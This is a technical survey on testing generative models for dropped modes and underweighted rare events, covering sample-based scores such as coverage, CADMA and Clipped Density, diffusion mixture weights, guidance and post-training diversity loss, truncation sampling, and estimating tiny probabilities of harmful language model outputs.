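The formula uses only the means and covariances, so it gives a distance of zero between two narrow clusters and the wide bell curve that forward KL fits to them, although most of the curve's samples fall outside both clusters. FID is also only weakly sensitive to small omissions. Leaving out a cluster with a share ε of the data changes the means and covariances roughly in proportion to ε. The formula in effect squares these changes, so losing one outcome in a thousand affects the score on a scale of one in a million. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) add in *Position* that such a score does not explain why a generator did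 badly.

The common alternatives are pairs of scores, one for realism and one for variety. They use balls in feature space, each centred on a sample and extending to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, where k is usually 3 or 5.

- Precision is the share of generated samples that lie inside at least one real sample's ball.
- Recall is the share of real samples that lie inside at least one generated sample's ball.
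- Density counts how many real balls each generated sample lies in, averages the counts and divides by k.
- Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated sample.

Precision and recall estimate only the supports of the two distributions, and a single outlier with a huge ball can distort them. Density and coverage reduce this problem, but coverage still counts a real sample as covered if its ball, which extends to its kth nearest real neighbour, contains just one generated sample. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the chance that the ball contains none is (p/(p+q))^k, where p is the real probability of the region and q is the model's. At k = 5, expected coverage in the region is therefore 0.97 if q equals p, 0.87 if q is half of p and 0.38 if q is a tenth of p. Coverage can also mislead when an event is very rare. If there are only four real examples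 of a child running out, a ball that must reach a fifth neighbour extends into ordinary driving, and ordinary simulated drives may make the missing event look covered.

### Sanity checks on the scores

Räisä and colleagues tested the two pairs of scores above, and four attempts to improve on them, on artificial data for which the right behaviour is known. These four pairs measure variety in different ways. Symmetric recall takes the lower of recall and coverage. Probabilistic recall replaces the sharp edge of each ball with a probability that falls with distance. Recall cover requires several generated samples near a real one. Integrated β-recall uses a trained network to map the data into a single large ball and compares successively larger portions of it.

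Two tests for dropped modes used real data with ten equal clusters in 1, 8 or 64 dimensions, and each set contained 1,000 samples. In the first, the generated data lost up to nine clusters one after another. In the second, nine clusters shrank together until they vanished. To pass either test, a score for variety had to fall by at least 0.2 overall, including at least 0.1 by the halfway point in the first test or by the 95 per cent point in the second. It also had to start near its maximum and end near its minimum for all three numbers of dimensions. A further test had five real clusters and between one and ten generated ones. The score had to rise as the generated data reproduced more of the real clusters, then stay high as invented clusters were added.

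| Score for variety | Clusters removed one by one | Nine clusters shrunk together | Clusters dropped, then invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | pass | fail | pass |
| Coverage | pass | pass | fail |
| Probabilistic recall | pass | pass | pass |
| Recall cover | fail | pass | fail |
| Symmetric recall | pass | fail | fail |
| Integrated β-recall | fail | fail | fail |

Only probabilistic recall passed all three checks, but in each it failed a stricter requirement that scores be within 0.05 of 1 where they should be. Coverage met that requirement in the two checks on dropping alone. All six of these scores failed when one wide cluster replaced two real ones, although the matching realism scores detected that error. Four of the six realism scores changed in at least one of the two checks on dropping alone, even though every remaining sample was as realistic as before.

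Passing these checks is also a low bar for safety work. By the end of a check, the model is missing 90 per cent of the real probability, and a score has to fall by only 0.2 to pass. A pass gives no reason to think the score would change if a model lost a hazard that makes up a thousandth of the data.

All the scores failed some of the same checks. None could reliably detect a large difference in one dimension when many others were identical, because the identical dimensions dominate the distance between points. A driving simulator could have this kind of error if it got everything right except the speed of pedestrians. All the scores also depended on the size of the data set, many of them even at around 10,000 samples, and the density score sometimes reached about 200, although its ideal value is near 1. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score can establish whether a model is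 good, as opposed to better than another. They tested the scores on toy distributions, but they argue that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to succeed on complicated data, which seems right.

### Newer scores

In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) try to give the scores an absolute meaning. Clipped Density limits the radius of each real ball to the median radius and caps each generated sample's contribution at 1. Without these limits, a flow trained on CIFAR-10 had a density of 2.47, far above the ideal, because four odd real images, among them a camouflaged cat and a toy ship on a stand, each had more than 10,000 generated samples in their balls. Over 48,000 of the 50,000 real balls contained no generated samples, and the flow's Clipped Density was 0.00.

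Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples in the ball around each real sample, up to k, so it falls when a model generates too few samples from a mode, even if it doesn't drop the mode entirely. A correction then makes the score fall linearly as noise images replace good samples. A set of 40 per cent real images and 60 per cent noise would score 0.4, about the best that any tested model reached on CIFAR-10. Many different faults could produce that score, so it doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the model's images are bad.

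On the benchmark of Räisä and colleagues, Clipped Coverage passed both checks on dropped clusters but failed the check on invented clusters. Salvy and colleagues dispute that failure. They argue that because the number of generated samples is fixed, invented clusters leave fewer samples for the real ones, so a score that measures how well the real clusters are filled should fall. This argument is reasonable and may apply to plain coverage too. They also consider it harsh to fail results of 0.947 and 0.941 against a threshold of 0.95. But the new scores still failed to detect a single wrong dimension among many, and they varied with sample size.

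Two of their other results matter more to someone looking for missing hazards. For a GAN that draws bedrooms, they sampled only from a central part of the noise distribution, which discards unusual images. Moderate restriction raised Clipped Coverage because dense regions filled up, and the score fell only when the restriction became severe. In a separate test, they added images of trucks only to the real set. They report that the score changed when trucks made up 0.00125 per cent of that set, but in a set of about 20,000 images that would be a quarter of one image. The test adds up to 2,500 trucks, so the figures are probably fractions printed as percentages, and the smallest share was more likely 0.125 per cent, or 25 images. Adding 25 trucks should still lower the score by only about 0.001, whereas in another of their experiments its standard deviation between samples of 50,000 was just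 under 0.01.

*CADMA* (2026) corrects for the way one generated sample can make many real ones look covered. It pairs real and generated samples one to one, allows a pair only if the generated sample lies in the real one's ball, and finds the largest possible number of pairs. The new coverage score is the share of real samples with a partner. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 real samples belong to some mode, that only 10 of 1,000 generated samples do, and that every ball still contains a generated sample. Ordinary coverage is then 1. CADMA finds 910 pairs, so its coverage is 0.91, and the other 0.09 is a separate score for mode dropping. The surplus of 90 generated samples elsewhere gives a score of 0.09 for mode collapse.

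But if the model produces none of that mode, the dropping score falls to zero, because it counts only real samples that have a generated sample nearby. Real samples without one lower the coverage score instead. In the paper's test with seven clusters, the dropping score rose as six of them shrank, then fell when they disappeared. Anyone who reads only this score could mistake the complete loss of a mode for an improvement.

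In controlled tests on artificial clusters and CIFAR-10 images, CADMA's coverage differed from the correct value by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.209 for ordinary coverage. CADMA can also identify the images behind a score. For one GAN, the uncovered real images included old-style aircraft and roosters, and the surplus generated images included red cars. The results depend on the feature network, on k (70 in the paper) and on equal sample sizes, and the evaluation was mainly on images. With enough samples and small enough balls, the matched share approaches Σ min(p(x), q(x)), which is 1 minus the total variation. If a model made collisions ten times too rare, as in the warehouse example, the matched share would therefore fall by only 0.0009.

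### Choosing a test

1. For an autoregressive model or a flow, start with ln q(x) on held-out real examples. Average it separately for each kind of outcome that matters and inspect the lowest individual values, since the overall average hides rare kinds. Then examine samples too, because a good score is compatible with 99 per cent noise. For a diffusion model or a variational autoencoder, treat the figure as a bound or an approximation. A GAN has none.

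2. For any model that can produce samples, train a classifier, but first run it on real against real. If the model is a predictor, study the large weights among real examples that the classifier did not train on, which point to dropped modes and thin tails. If it is an actor, study the small weights among its own samples, which point to invented behaviour. For a world model, give the classifier the situation and the action as inputs, and match each real outcome with a generated one for the same situation and action.

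3. If the real examples are too few to train a classifier, or the aim is only to compare versions of a model, use the scores based on samples. Precision and Clipped Density are suited to invented outcomes. For dropped modes, read CADMA's coverage and dropping scores together with the share of real samples that have no generated neighbour. Compute each score for two real sets of the same size as well, to see what a perfect model would get.

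4. For small displacements, measure the distance in the quantity that matters, such as metres between cars, and not the density ratio.

5. For a hazard with fewer than a few dozen real examples, none of these methods gives a reliable ratio. It is better to count the hazard directly in a very large number of samples and compare the result with outside records of how often it happens. Counting duplicates among the samples can reveal a model with too little variety, and training the same kind of model on an artificial language with known probabilities can show how it treats rare events in general.

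## Checking for outcomes the model leaves out

A model can leave out a whole kind of outcome because of how developers trained it or how people sample from it. In GANs, the usual cause is the training objective. Diffusion models can lose a kind of outcome through the noise schedule or the guidance setting, and language models can lose one through post-training or the decoding method. Post-training and decoding can remove outcomes that the network had already learned, so testers should examine samples drawn with the settings that people will use.

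### GANs and the duplicate test

A GAN's generator learns only from how the discriminator responds to the generator's own samples. If a generator of street scenes stops producing scenes with children, the discriminator may learn to classify every scene with a child as real. But none of the generator's samples are close to such a scene, so the generator receives no gradient that would lead it to produce them again.

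*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* and related work, summarised in the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), quantify this weakness. If the discriminator has m parameters, a generator that produces only about m·log m/ε² different images can bring the training objective within ε of its optimum, however varied the data are. A good value of the objective therefore cannot rule out that a GAN produces few images. The theorem does not show that real GANs do so, because with a million parameters and ε = 0.1 the formula gives 1.4 billion images, ignoring an unknown constant. A similar theorem holds for BiGANs, which also train an encoder to turn images back into noise.

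Arora and Zhang's *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), written when GANs were the leading image generators, proposed a simple test based on the birthday paradox to estimate how many different images a generator can produce. Suppose a generator produces N different images equally often. A set of s samples contains about s²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the chance of no duplicate is roughly exp(−s²/2N). This falls to one half when s is about 1.18·√N, which is why 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. The tester draws larger sets until duplicates become likely, then takes s² as a rough estimate of N. If 400 samples are enough, the estimate is 160,000 images (the more exact formula, s = 1.18·√N, gives 115,000).

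*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) lists results for generators of small face pictures trained on 200,000 photographs. DCGAN, a standard design at the time, had a variety of 160,000 faces, or 0.8 times the size of the training set, and a version that combined several generators did no better. ALI, which also trains an encoder, reached a million faces, five times the size of the training set. The paper's own generator, which produced larger pictures and was trained on 20,000 photographs, reached about 60,000 faces. That estimate used a face-recognition network to identify duplicates. All of these numbers are small compared with the variety of human faces.

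The test can also flag a generator that produces a huge number of different images. If one image has 10 per cent of the probability, 20 samples will contain it at least twice 61 per cent of the time, however varied the rest are. Arora and Zhang accept this, because such a generator would be faulty anyway. The test also doesn't use real data, which is a more serious limit for safety work. A simulator with millions of different adults and no children would pass, so a tester still needs the coverage scores described earlier.

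### Can a diffusion model learn how common each mode is?

A diffusion model learns the score, the gradient of the log density. Suppose the real data form two clusters far apart, with shares π and 1 − π. Inside the first cluster the density is π·p₁(x), where p₁ is the density of that cluster alone, and the score is

∇ ln(π·p₁(x)) = ∇ ln π + ∇ ln p₁(x) = ∇ ln p₁(x)

because π is a constant. The share has dropped out. A network could therefore have the exact score throughout both clusters and contain no information about which of them is more common.

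*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) described this limitation. If the density between the clusters is positive, it determines each cluster's share of the probability, but the training data may contain few or no examples from that region. The paper suggested separating the clusters with a clustering algorithm, fitting a model to each and weighting each model by the number of examples in its cluster.

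Later papers usually credit the observation to Wenliang and Kanagawa (2021). *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) illustrates it with a mixture of two bell curves. When the curves are far apart, the Fisher divergence, which averages the squared difference between two scores, is nearly the same for every mixing proportion. The paper's own test on count data, which used a discrete version of this divergence, found the right proportion only when the two components overlapped.

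OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) conclude in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* that objectives based on score matching cannot reliably recover the weights of disconnected regions. They compare a mixture weighted 2/3 and 1/3 to mixtures whose left mode has between 0.2 and 0.8 of the probability. The scores are almost identical when a little noise is added.

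Diffusion models often reproduce the clusters in their training data in about the right proportions. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. A diffusion network learns the score at every noise level, and with enough noise the clusters overlap. A noisy example in the overlap could have come from either cluster, so the score there is an average of the two clusters' scores, weighted by the probability that the example came from each. That probability depends on how common each cluster is.

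Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 9 apart illustrate how much difference the noise makes. In clean data, only about three examples in a million lie beyond the midpoint, so the training set has almost no examples in the region where the score depends on the shares. The usual noising process moves the centres together and keeps the standard deviation at 1. Once the centres are 3 apart, 7 per cent of examples lie beyond the midpoint. The sampler passes through these noise levels as it turns pure noise into a finished sample, and most paths turn towards one cluster or the other at this stage. The scores at low noise, which do not reflect the shares, mostly add detail within a cluster.

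Dennehy and colleagues prove two theorems. One applies to a mixture of two components of any shape, and compares estimates of one component's share from imperfect observations of the score. If the clean score barely changes with the share and the score at some intermediate noise level changes enough, the best estimator that uses the clean score has a worst-case squared error at least twice as large as the best one that uses the noisy score. The noise adds no information to the data. The share could already be estimated from the clean data by counting the examples in each cluster, but it barely affects the clean score. The theorem explains the mechanism, but as the paper acknowledges, a tester cannot check it by computation for a particular model.

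The other theorem concerns two bell-shaped clusters and a linear noise schedule, under which the rate of noising rises steadily. It uses a sensitivity index, L, which is the smallest value that the ratio of the score error to the squared error in the share can take. If ℓ is the score error averaged over all noise levels, then

(error in the share)² ≤ ℓ / L

The theorem gives a positive lower limit on L that does not depend on the number of dimensions. For clusters 9 apart, L is at least 0.37 according to the paper's text and at least 0.27 according to a caption. With the higher figure, a score error of 0.001 limits the error in a cluster's share to about 0.05. That is a small error for a cluster with 40 per cent of the data, but a model could omit a cluster with 1 per cent entirely and still be within the limit. The limit is probably pessimistic for such a small cluster, because L is lowest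 when the shares are equal. A tester also cannot work out ℓ from the training loss, which is ℓ plus a constant that depends on the unknown data distribution.

### Noise schedules that distort the shares

The index L is an average over the noise schedule, so spending less time at the noise levels where the clusters overlap reduces L roughly in proportion. Dennehy and colleagues tested the effect with two clusters in ten dimensions, one of which had 60 per cent of the data. They used the exact score, so there was no network error, and took 100 sampling steps. As they altered the schedule to lower L, their sample estimates of that share became more biased and more variable, but the centres and widths of the clusters stayed accurate.

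A repeat of the experiment used trained networks on handwritten digits, with a mixture of 40 per cent ones and 60 per cent eights. With a linear schedule, the share of ones in the samples was within 1 per cent of the right value. With a schedule that cut L to a tenth, the relative error was 31 per cent, which would mean a share of about 28 or 52 per cent. The digits looked as good as those from the linear schedule, so a tester who judged the samples one by one would have missed the error.

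Developers often change the schedule after training to reduce the number of sampling steps. A model that generated each cluster in the right proportion during testing could stop doing so after this change. Both experiments used large clusters, so they don't show how well a diffusion model reproduces a cluster that makes up one example in a thousand.

The two sides of the dispute are partly discussing different outputs. OuYang and colleagues train networks to give an energy, which is the negative log density up to a constant, because some applications need densities as well as samples. At low noise, such an energy can have the right slope throughout both clusters but the wrong height difference between them. The samples may still be correct, because the sampler also uses higher noise levels. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression*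 (2026) is compatible with both views, since it proves for a related statistical model that the training signal for the weights vanishes at any fixed noise level as the components move apart. A diffusion model avoids this only because it also learns at noise levels where the clusters still overlap. Counting a diffusion model's samples is therefore safer than comparing low-noise energies between clusters.

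For people who need the energies, OuYang and colleagues add a second training task in which the network predicts which noise level an example came from. The right answer depends on how the densities at different levels compare, so the task links each cluster's density at low noise to the levels where the shares are visible. They prove that combining this task with score matching makes the true distributions the only optimum.

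### Larger numbers of modes

*Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (Wu and Cai, 2026) gives a theoretical estimate of how many examples a diffusion sampler needs when the data have many separate modes, assuming that each mode lies in its own flat subspace of at most k dimensions. The sampler can come within a Wasserstein distance ε of the true distribution with about ε^(−k) examples (or ε^(−2) if k is below 2), however many dimensions the full data have. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 10,000 examples when k is 2 and ten billion when k is 5.

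The result is of little use for rare hazards. It requires every mode to have at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have if all modes were equally likely. A model within a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 of the true distribution could also omit a cluster with a thousandth of the probability if its outcomes lay 5 units from the rest. Wu and Cai prove the result for a specially constructed score estimator, not for a neural network.

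Small networks fit data much worse as the number of modes grows. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025) trained four-layer networks on a square grid of bell-shaped clusters, keeping the network size and amount of training fixed. The KL divergence between the data and the model rose quickly with the number of clusters. The same design fitted well when given the label of the cluster to produce, and labels inferred from the data worked almost as well as the true ones.

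This is weaker evidence of mode dropping than it looks. The clusters have a variance of 0.1 and are 1 unit apart, so neighbours overlap, and an overall KL divergence does not distinguish missing clusters from blurred ones or from invalid samples between them. The remedy also moves part of the problem to an earlier stage. Lavoie and colleagues generate images in two stages, first drawing a code that describes the content and then an image that fits the code. If the first stage never draws a certain code, the second never shows the content it describes. A driving simulator that takes the type of scene as an input has the same weakness. It may depict every scene accurately, but the proportions of each type depend on the person or process that chooses the scenes.

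### What guidance does to a minority mode

Most people who generate images from a prompt use classifier-free guidance, which makes the result match the prompt more closely. At each step the sampler computes a direction of movement with the prompt and another without it, and exaggerates the difference:

v_guided(x) = γ·v(x | prompt) + (1 − γ)·v(x)

With γ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prompted model. Higher values usually produce cleaner but less varied images. In results that Lavoie and colleagues compiled for DiT-XL/2, an image model trained on ImageNet, guidance raised precision from 0.67 to 0.83 and lowered recall from 0.67 to 0.57. The FID improved from 9.62 to 2.27, so a developer who tracked only FID would have missed the loss of variety.

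*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the guided distribution exactly for a simplified case. The prompted distribution consists of several bell-shaped clusters at equal distances from a centre, and the unprompted one is a single bell curve at that centre. Guidance pushes the clusters outwards and multiplies the density by a factor that is largest at the sample produced from starting noise of exactly zero, so images concentrate around a kind of prototype.

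The paper tests for this effect in FLUX-Klein-9B, a large image model, using prompts that gave a nearly even split between two modes, such as a subject facing left or right. 512 images were generated at each guidance setting γ. As γ rose, more of the images fell in the same mode as the zero-noise image, but the other mode did not disappear, and the paper describes the collapse as bounded.

That description could mislead someone who is interested in a minority mode, which the experiments did not include. The theory does allow unequal clusters. In one dimension, if a minority cluster has a share π without guidance and the clusters are well separated, the formula implies that its share under guidance is

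1 − Φ(√γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The reason is that the sampler maps noise to data in order, so the minority cluster comes from the outermost part of the noise. The guided flow would keep the shares intact only if the starting noise were √γ times as wide as it is. With noise of the normal width, fewer draws are extreme enough to reach the minority cluster.

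| Share without guidance | Share at γ = 2 | Share at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 17% | 9% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.0002% |

Equally likely modes stay equally likely at any guidance strength, but a 1 per cent mode becomes thousands of times rarer at γ = 4. Real image models have thousands of dimensions, so their behaviour may differ greatly from these figures, and the prototype need not belong to the largest mode. Estimating a hazard's rate from guided samples still requires first checking how the rate changes as γ is lowered to 1.

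### Language models after post-training

A base language model is trained only to predict text, so its q approximates the distribution of human writing. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions, answer well and refuse some requests. This change to q is intended, but post-training usually also makes the model's answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found this effect in summaries, and studies from 2025 that found it in reasoning and open-ended writing.

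The paper traces the loss of diversity through the training of Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers publish a checkpoint after every stage. It compares 13 models on 15 tasks with four measures of diversity. In the Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the larger drop comes during supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers (here, a narrow set of reasoning texts from another model). Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, causes a larger drop in the Instruct models than in the Think models, so a method's effect can depend on the data used before it. The paper also finds that the loss lies in the weights and not in the format of written-out reasoning, so changing the format would probably not restore diversity.

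Reinforcement learning can further narrow the range of outputs a model produces. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. They grouped a model's solutions into the same strategy if training tends to raise or lower their probabilities together. On a set of mathematics problems, these strategies largely matched the solution methods a person would recognise.

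Huang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five common recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from the original model. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose at first and later fell abruptly under all five. They argue that accuracy falls because training moves almost all of the probability for each problem to a single strategy, while a model needs a range of strategies to solve many different problems. Their proof assumes particular relations between the learning rate and the length of the solutions, and the result holds only with high probability, so some runs may not behave this way.

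They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent the concentration, as the exp(reward/β) formula of GX-Chen and colleagues already implied. Another common penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also fails to prevent it if the gap in rewards is large enough.

Accuracy is a late warning, since much of the variety has gone by the time it falls. Huang and colleagues therefore propose an index that developers can compute during training. For each of several sampled solutions, they take the gradient of its log probability with respect to the network's raw outputs, v, and calculate

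|Σv|² / Σ|v|²

The index is about 1 when the gradients are unrelated and rises as they align. It passed an alarm threshold of 1.013 before accuracy fell. The threshold was set on models that had not yet had this kind of training. Prompting the model with several solution methods and balancing how fast each one improved could delay or avoid the fall. This raised scores by up to 13.4 percentage points over the other recipes.

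Losing possible replies matters most when the model is used as a predictor. If a company uses a post-trained model to simulate its customers, the missing replies are ones that real customers would give. In an assistant, a narrower range of replies may be the purpose of the training, but post-training only makes harmful replies less likely, not impossible.

### Where exact zeros come from

A language model turns its raw scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

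q(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

An exponential is always positive, so every token, and therefore every possible text, has a nonzero probability, though it may be extremely small. Exact zeros appear when a probability is too small for the computer to represent or when the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens.

Hewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why people truncate a language model's distribution when sampling. Maximum-likelihood training heavily penalizes a model for giving zero probability to a word that occurs, so a model does well to spread a little probability over all words, including those that make no sense in the context. In this account, a trained model is a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution, and truncation tries to remove the smoothing.

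The same thing happens in n-gram models, which are older and simpler and count how often each word follows the preceding few words. Most combinations never occur in the training text, so developers add some probability to all of them, which is called smoothing. Hewitt and colleagues show that a 5-gram model generates locally coherent text without smoothing, but nonsense when it is smoothed evenly over the vocabulary. A single word drawn from the added probability creates a context that never occurred in the training text, and from then on the model picks every word at random from the whole vocabulary, with equal probability.

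A small amount of smoothing is enough to spoil a long text. If 1 per cent of the words come from the smoothing part, the log-likelihood falls by at most 0.01 nats per word, but 63 per cent of 100-word texts contain at least one such word. Truncation removes most of these errors, but it also removes rare real words, because it depends only on a word's combined probability and not on how much of that probability comes from smoothing.

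Suppose an autoregressive model gives the warehouse robot's four stops exactly their true probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.099 and 0.001. Nucleus sampling, a common form of truncation, keeps the most likely outcomes until their total probability reaches a chosen level and discards the rest. At a level of 0.95 it keeps the first three stops and never produces the collision, which turns a perfect model into model (c). At 0.90 it also discards the blocked aisle. For a model that chooses actions instead of predicting outcomes, the same cut-off can be a useful safeguard, provided the harmful actions are the unlikely ones.

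Other models assign zero probability to some outcomes by design. A deterministic predictor returns a single next state for each situation and action, so it rules out every other state. If a driving model always predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, repeated runs from the same starting point will never show the pedestrian stepping out. Rounding can have a similar effect. *CountsDiff* (Soatto, Hoel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a diffusion model for counts collapses to zero if it rounds its predictions to the nearest whole number, because every value below 0.5 becomes 0. The paper's method rounds at random instead, so a prediction of 0.3 has a 30% chance of becoming 1.

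A GAN assigns zero probability density to almost every real image because, as Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out, the images it can generate occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible images. With 100 random numbers as input, that surface has at most 100 dimensions, while the space of 256 × 256 colour images has 196,608. A zero is therefore little evidence of danger, since the surface may pass very close to the real image. A tester can instead check whether the generator produces anything within a chosen distance of that image. Normalizing flows avoid the problem because their input noise has as many dimensions as the data.

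### Removing zeros by mixing

Developers can remove zeros on purpose by mixing a broad distribution, u, into the model:

q_new(x) = 0.99·q(x) + 0.01·u(x)

As with the white-noise mixture of Theis and colleagues, the log probability of any outcome can fall only by a limited amount, here at most −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats. Every outcome now has at least a hundredth of the probability that u gives it. For model (c) of the warehouse robot, with u spread evenly over the four stops, the probability of a collision rises from zero to 0.0025. The forward KL drops from infinity to 0.0006, although the model now predicts collisions two and a half times as often as they occur.

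Mixing in u works well with four possible outcomes but much less well with a great many. If u covers all possible images evenly, it gives each real scene so little probability that no sampler would ever produce it. The ratio p/q is then finite but extremely large. Mixing only helps in practice if u concentrates on plausible hazards, so someone has to think of them beforehand.

The mixture also gives some probability to impossible outcomes, such as a pedestrian inside a parked car. In a model that chooses actions, one action in a hundred would come from the broad distribution, and those actions could be far more dangerous than the zero probabilities the mixture was meant to remove.

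### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Sampling can show that a model includes an outcome, but it cannot prove that the model gives the outcome zero probability. If the outcome has probability q, the chance that it never appears in n samples is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−nq). When q = 3/n, this is about 5 per cent. If the outcome never appears in n samples, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that q is below about 3/n.

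Suppose no child runs out in 100,000 simulated drives past the school. The model's probability of this event is then below about 0.00003. The true rate is 0.00001, so the model's probability could be correct, a tenth of the true rate, or zero. After 300,000 drives in which no child runs out, it would be doubtful that the model has the right rate. It would take three million such drives to conclude that its probability is less than a tenth of the true rate.

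In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) look for ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without having to observe it. They choose a model, a distribution of inputs and a property of the output, then estimate how often the property holds. Plain sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because it estimates both as zero. In their test case, the model always outputs its most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input, and they estimate the probability that the output is a particular token.

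Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce the target token, draw such inputs far more often than they would normally occur, and weight each one to correct for this. If a tenth of the drawn inputs produce the token and each of those is ten million times more common among the draws than in normal use, the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁸. The search may miss some kinds of input that produce the token. The estimate will then usually be too low, and nothing in the result will show it.

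Another approach works with the network's internal activations instead of its input text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) defines the event as the final layer's activations giving the target token a higher score than any other. Activations are continuous numbers, so an algorithm can move towards the event in small steps, which is hard to do with whole words. The paper tests its method on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. But like Wu and Hilton's work, it considers only a single output token, whereas most harmful replies are much longer.

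*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents Weighted Ensemble, a method that suits longer replies. It samples only from the original model and requires no further training. At intervals, it uses the model's internal representations to estimate which partial replies are most likely to lead to the event, and shifts the sampling effort towards them. Methods of this kind divide a partial reply's weight among its copies, so the extra sampling does not inflate the estimate.

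Suppose a dangerous reply always starts with an opening that the model writes once in a thousand times, and that the dangerous part follows one in a thousand of these openings. A dangerous reply then has a probability of one in a million, so a tester would need about three million complete replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. With Weighted Ensemble, the tester could start 10,000 replies, of which about ten would have the opening, and make 1,000 copies of each of those ten. About ten of the copies would end in the dangerous part. Each copy has a weight of 10⁻⁷, so the estimate is 10⁻⁶, using about 20,000 partial replies.

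Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, for both small and large models. The method depends on recognising openings that are likely to lead to a dangerous reply, so it is little better than plain sampling when a dangerous reply begins like any other.

All of these methods estimate q, the model's own probability. For a language model that acts, q is the quantity that matters. At a billion replies a day, even q = 10⁻⁹ means about one harmful reply daily. For a simulator, the tester still has to compare q with outside records.

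## Checking whether rare events get too little probability

Testing whether a model gives rare events too little probability requires their true probabilities, which nobody knows for real text, traffic or weather. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) therefore replaced English with an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute exactly.

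### A language with known probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues trained a medium-sized GPT-2 language model on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated its distribution as the truth, p. They drew 1 million sentences from it and trained new models on them: GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and an LSTM, an older type of network, about as large as GPT-2 small. They then drew another 500,000 sentences from p as a test set and computed an error for each:

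error(x) = ln q(x) − ln p(x)

An error of −2.3 means that the new model makes the sentence ten times too rare.

Most of the test sentences had negative errors. This is expected, because the average error over sentences drawn from p is −KL(p‖q), which is never positive. The errors also grew as the sentences became rarer, which is more informative. GPT-2 medium did slightly better than GPT-2 small, but the difference was usually within the margin of error.

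Rare sentences tend to be long, and small errors on each token add up over a long sentence. To test whether this explained the pattern, LeBrun and colleagues multiplied the average error per token by the length of the sentence. Long sentences had larger errors than this predicted, so length is only part of the explanation.

They also tracked the errors during training. After about five passes through the data, GPT-2 medium gave almost exactly the right probability to the sentences it was trained on, including the rarest. It still gave too little probability to the test sentences, so testing on the training sentences would have missed the error.

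Training on more data reduced the errors at first, but they then levelled off for most of the distribution, and the models still gave rare sentences too little probability. GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and the LSTM each trained on 30 million sentences, in 60 fresh batches of 500,000. Versions of GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary web text showed the same pattern after further training on the artificial language.

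The models did not overestimate the probability of common sentences, so the missing probability had gone elsewhere. To find it, LeBrun and colleagues made 15 million strings by applying up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, where each edit swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced a token. GPT-2 medium got the probabilities about right for strings with a few edits, but overestimated them for strings with more edits and for random strings of tokens. This fits the account that a trained language model is a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution.

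GPT-2 large has less than a billion parameters, far fewer than current models. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment at a larger scale, so the size of the error in today's models is unknown. The experiment was also easy in one respect, because the true distribution was a GPT-2's, which another GPT-2 can in principle match. Real language probably has more structure. When LeBrun and colleagues changed how evenly the artificial language spread its probability, the models had larger errors on the more concentrated versions, so the errors on real language could be larger too.

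### A tail that is too heavy and too light

A generative model can give too much probability to its tail as a whole and too little to the rare events that really happen. Suppose that common sentences make up 90 per cent of a language, and the other 10 per cent consists of a million rare sentences, each with a probability of one in ten million. Suppose also that a model gives 88 per cent to the common sentences, 6 per cent to the rare ones and 6 per cent to billions of ungrammatical strings. The model's individually improbable outputs add up to 12 per cent instead of 10, which makes the tail look too heavy. But a rare sentence gets, on average, only 60 per cent of its true probability.

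Too little probability on valid rare outcomes matters most in a model used to predict, while probability on invalid outcomes matters most in one used to choose actions. A tester therefore has to separate the two kinds of outcome before comparing the total probability the model gives the valid ones with their true total.

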